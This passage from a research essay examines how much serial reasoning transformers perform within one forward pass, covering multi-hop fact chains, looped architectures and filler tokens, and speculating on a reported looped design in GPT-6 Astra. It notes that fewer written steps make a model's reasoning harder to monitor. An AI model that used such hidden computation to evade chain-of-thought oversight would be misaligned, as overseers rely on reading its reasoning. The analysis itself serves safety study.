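The curriculum figures leave out the easier questions, which numbered 132,000 in the four-hop case. Counting them, the total is still less than an eighth of two million. The order of the examples mattered a lot. When Yao and colleagues mixed the same easier questions with the four-hop ones from the start, the network still needed two million four-hop questions.

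They suggest that a curriculum lets the network build its procedure one hop at a time. Without a curriculum, the parts for the first three hops appeared at about the same point in training. Deng and colleagues' training method, which removes written steps a few at a time, may work for a similar reason.

Yao and colleagues attribute the growth in required data to the number of possible combinations of relations, not the number of facts in each chain. When they allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions, 20,000 questions were enough for four hops. This supports their explanation less than it seems to, because the network could store the combined effect of the first two hops as a single fact about each person, leaving only three lookups in a row. The restricted task also has no more possible questions than the two-hop task.

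The trained network used the slow method of one lookup after another rather than joining in pairs. Using probes at the last token, the researchers could decode all three intermediate people and the answer. They also replaced activations with those from a question that differed in one of these people. The replacement had the largest effect in the first layer for the first person, in layers 2 and 3 for the second, and in later layers for later people.

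Yao and colleagues also varied the number of layers, using a smaller world of 250 people and ten relations:

| Layers | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 13% | 25% |
| 3 | 96% | 55% | 38% |
| 4 | 97% | 100% | 83% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 95% |

So the number of layers matters when each hop requires a stored fact, and each extra hop takes roughly one more layer. But extra layers couldn't make up for too little training data. The five-layer network got 95% on four hops after training on 80,000 four-hop questions. After training on half as many questions, the usual 12-layer network got 9%, and GPT-2 Large, with 36 layers, got 11%.

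This may partly explain why large models complete fewer than ten chained operations in one forward pass. Ordinary text probably contains many combinations of two steps and few of five, so a model trains on few long chains, however many layers it has. But the largest network in these experiments had about 770 million parameters, and nobody seems to have measured the same growth in a frontier model.

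### How many layers does one step use?

In a long latent chain, each result must be ready early enough for the next step to use it. In *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) measured how early small networks retrieve a single fact. They trained the networks on invented biographies of 20,000 to 100,000 people and used probes to see when facts such as a person's birth city became readable.

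In ordinary networks with 44 or 88 layers, readability reached half its final value only after 81% to 99% of the layers. This leaves few layers for a second lookup, at least if it needs the first result in the form the probes read. If training rewards only the final output, it also does not push the network to finish early.

In looped networks with the same total depth, the halfway point came after 23% to 65% of the depth. When Massoli and colleagues instead trained these networks to produce the answer after every loop, the facts became almost fully readable after the first loop in all eight versions tested, so the timing depended on the training and wasn't fixed by the architecture.

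Large models may use their layers inefficiently for the same reason. Yao and colleagues needed only five layers for four hops, while Qwen2.5 32B, which has 64 layers, reached a depth of only three on nested function calls at 80% accuracy. The comparison is rough, because Qwen also has to handle ordinary language and many other tasks, and its errors may come from noise that accumulates along the chain. Still, the gap suggests that large models could complete considerably longer chains without extra layers.

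### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer gets more depth from the same layers by running them more than once. Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open-weight model with 22 layers. After the first pass, the vectors go through all 22 layers again, so the total depth is 44 layers, but the model stores weights for only 22.

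Looped transformers have a particular advantage on latent chains because they send late results back through earlier layers. An ordinary transformer can't apply a fact or procedure stored only in layer 10 to a result that first appears in layer 30. Biran and colleagues found signs of this problem when they corrected many wrong answers by copying late vectors back to earlier layers. One study in Raschka's survey found that loops barely changed the amount of stored information but improved performance on multi-step mathematics.

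Massoli and colleagues examined two looped networks that Kohli and colleagues released in 2026. Both run a block of four layers repeatedly and answer questions about stored facts without writing out steps. One was trained on chains of up to 13 hops, always with six loops, and the other on chains of up to 22 hops, with a varying number of loops.

| Network | Loops for 6 hops | Loops for 12 hops |
|---|---|---|
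| Six loops in training | 4 | 6 |
| Varying loops in training | 2 | 5 |

The table shows the first loop at which accuracy reached 80%. Each loop has four layers, so one hop took between 1.3 and 2.7 layers. The second network needed 8 layers for six hops and 20 for twelve. If it had been joining links in pairs, doubling the number of hops would have added only one more round of joining.

Intermediate entities appeared in the activations in the order of the chain. When Massoli and colleagues replaced the part of a vector that encodes one of these entities, the later entities and the answer changed to match. If the replacement came from a question that led to the same entity through a different relation, the answer stayed the same in more than 99.5% of cases. The networks were evidently using the intermediate results rather than recognizing whole questions.

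Training affected the number of loops too. Three retrained networks with a variable number of loops needed seven loops for 13-hop chains when they had been trained on chains of up to 13 hops. After further training on chains of up to 19 hops, they needed fewer. These networks were trained only on a small artificial world with a vocabulary of 217 tokens, so they show what looping can do, but not what it does in a commercial model.

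### GPT-6 Astra

Just before Astra's release, the news site The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth, another name for looping. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues criticized the report for causing undue alarm. According to Fortune (2026), they said OpenAI had limited how far it uses the looped architecture. This implies that Astra uses loops to some extent. Raschka, writing after the release, still described looping as an unconfirmed but very likely rumor. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the number of layers or loops.

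Pachocki said that the "depth of the computation graph" of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* takes this to mean that Astra's hidden serial depth isn't much larger than GPT-4's. Raschka points out that the statement would also be true of a model with no loops and twice as many ordinary layers as GPT-4.

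The statement limits the total depth but not how the model divides it between layers and loops. Suppose GPT-4 had 120 layers (the real number isn't public). A model twice as deep could run 120 layers twice or 24 layers ten times. The 24-layer version would have ten chances to use each stored fact, compared with two for the 120-layer version.

On LatentMathBench, outsiders measured Astra's 50% length at about seven times GPT-4's. If both models used the same number of layers per operation, twice the depth would make chains only about twice as long. The remaining factor of 3.5 must come from something else, such as operations that use fewer layers, steps the network combines, fewer errors per step, or shortcuts.

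The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is weaker evidence. Sol could be half as deep as GPT-4 and Astra twice as deep, which would keep both within a factor of two of GPT-4 but make Astra four times as deep as Sol. Depth alone could then account for Astra's three- to fourfold lead. It would be strange for OpenAI to have built Sol that way, but Pachocki's statement doesn't rule it out.

Astra's lead over Sol was smaller on the 24 factual questions that Subramani wrote, but Astra did at least as well as Sol on every one.

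Subramani now leans towards looping as the explanation. A loop gives a model repeated access to stored facts. It also returns a whole vector to the early layers, and a vector can carry much more information than a single written token. This explanation fits the experiments on small looped networks and would explain how chains could grow much faster than depth. But no one outside OpenAI can compare Astra with a version that has no loops.

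Raschka thinks that better training methods and data account for most of Astra's overall improvement, and that The Information overestimated the contribution of looping. According to Subramani, OpenAI's explanation is that Astra is simply more intelligent. Subramani objects that this isn't really an explanation, since some specific mechanism must allow the extra steps. That's fair, but training can supply such a mechanism. In experiments by Yao and colleagues, a network trained with a curriculum learned a working four-hop procedure, while the same architecture trained without it on the same number of four-hop questions failed.

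OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra can solve problems with fewer written steps than Sol, and gives this as one reason why Astra's reasoning text is harder to monitor. Either looping or training could reduce the number of written steps.

Shortcuts and contamination (training on the test questions) seem less likely to be the main cause, because Astra leads on the XOR chains and on newly written questions. The remaining candidates are looping and training, which may well work together. Astra probably differs from Sol in both, so comparing the two models can't separate the effects of looping from those of training.

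### Filler tokens

Filler tokens barely increase the maximum serial depth of an ordinary transformer, because they add token positions but no layers. For Gemma 3 27B, adding 500 filler tokens to a 1,000-token prompt raises the maximum by about 12 elementary steps, or 0.1%.

But filler sometimes helps a lot on problems that look serial. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, with dots, counting numbers or letters of the alphabet between the question and the answer. The tests covered four kinds of task, including small systems of equations. In one example, ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, and the model must find 3da − 79. This takes four operations in a row, with intermediate values of 102, 81 and 243 and an answer of 164.

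| Task | Model | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recalled number plus a given number | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| Sum of two recalled numbers | DeepSeek V3 | 21% | 24% |
| Sum of two recalled numbers | Kimi K2 | 27% | 36% |
| Last letter of a name the model must recall | DeepSeek V3 | 61% | 70% |
| System of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% |
| System of equations | Kimi K2 | 18% | 36% |

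The choice of filler symbols didn't matter much, although scrambled sequences helped less. Filler placed before the question didn't help at all, as one would expect if the model uses the extra columns to work on the question.

The activations support this. Without filler, DeepSeek V3 worked through the equations at the answer position, with early values in lower layers and the answer in higher ones. With 25 filler dots, the same values appeared in the same layer order but were spread across the filler positions. Brauer and colleagues conclude that this looks more like an ordinary single pass with more room than like written reasoning.

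They also took pairs of problems with the same arithmetic but a different middle value, and copied the stored activations at the filler positions from the first problem into the second. On average, the first problem's answer rose from about 236th to 15th in the model's ranking of possible tokens. It became the top answer in only 6% of cases, so the activations at the filler positions influence the answer but don't determine it.

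If filler fixes a wrong answer, a shortage of layers can't be the only problem, because filler adds no layers. The model may have had trouble fitting the whole calculation into a few columns. For example, when DeepSeek V3 gave a wrong answer for the sum of two recalled numbers, its activations often contained both numbers but not the sum. Alternatively, the extra columns may allow a different method with more parallel work and fewer steps in a row.

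Astra also benefits from filler. In the experiments behind its time-horizon estimate, counting numbers after the problem raised its direct-answer score on competition mathematics:

| Filler tokens | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 77% |
| 10 | 79% |
| 50 | 84% |
| 100 | 87% |
| 500 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 89% |

The gain from 500 filler tokens equals more than half the number of problems Astra had been getting wrong. If Astra passes nothing extra between positions, as seems to be the case, a lack of layers wasn't the only cause of those failures. On another test, "hash", the gain was only about four points from a base of 20%, so more room doesn't help equally on every test. In a model that did feed late results into the early layers of the next position, each filler token would add serial depth as well as room.
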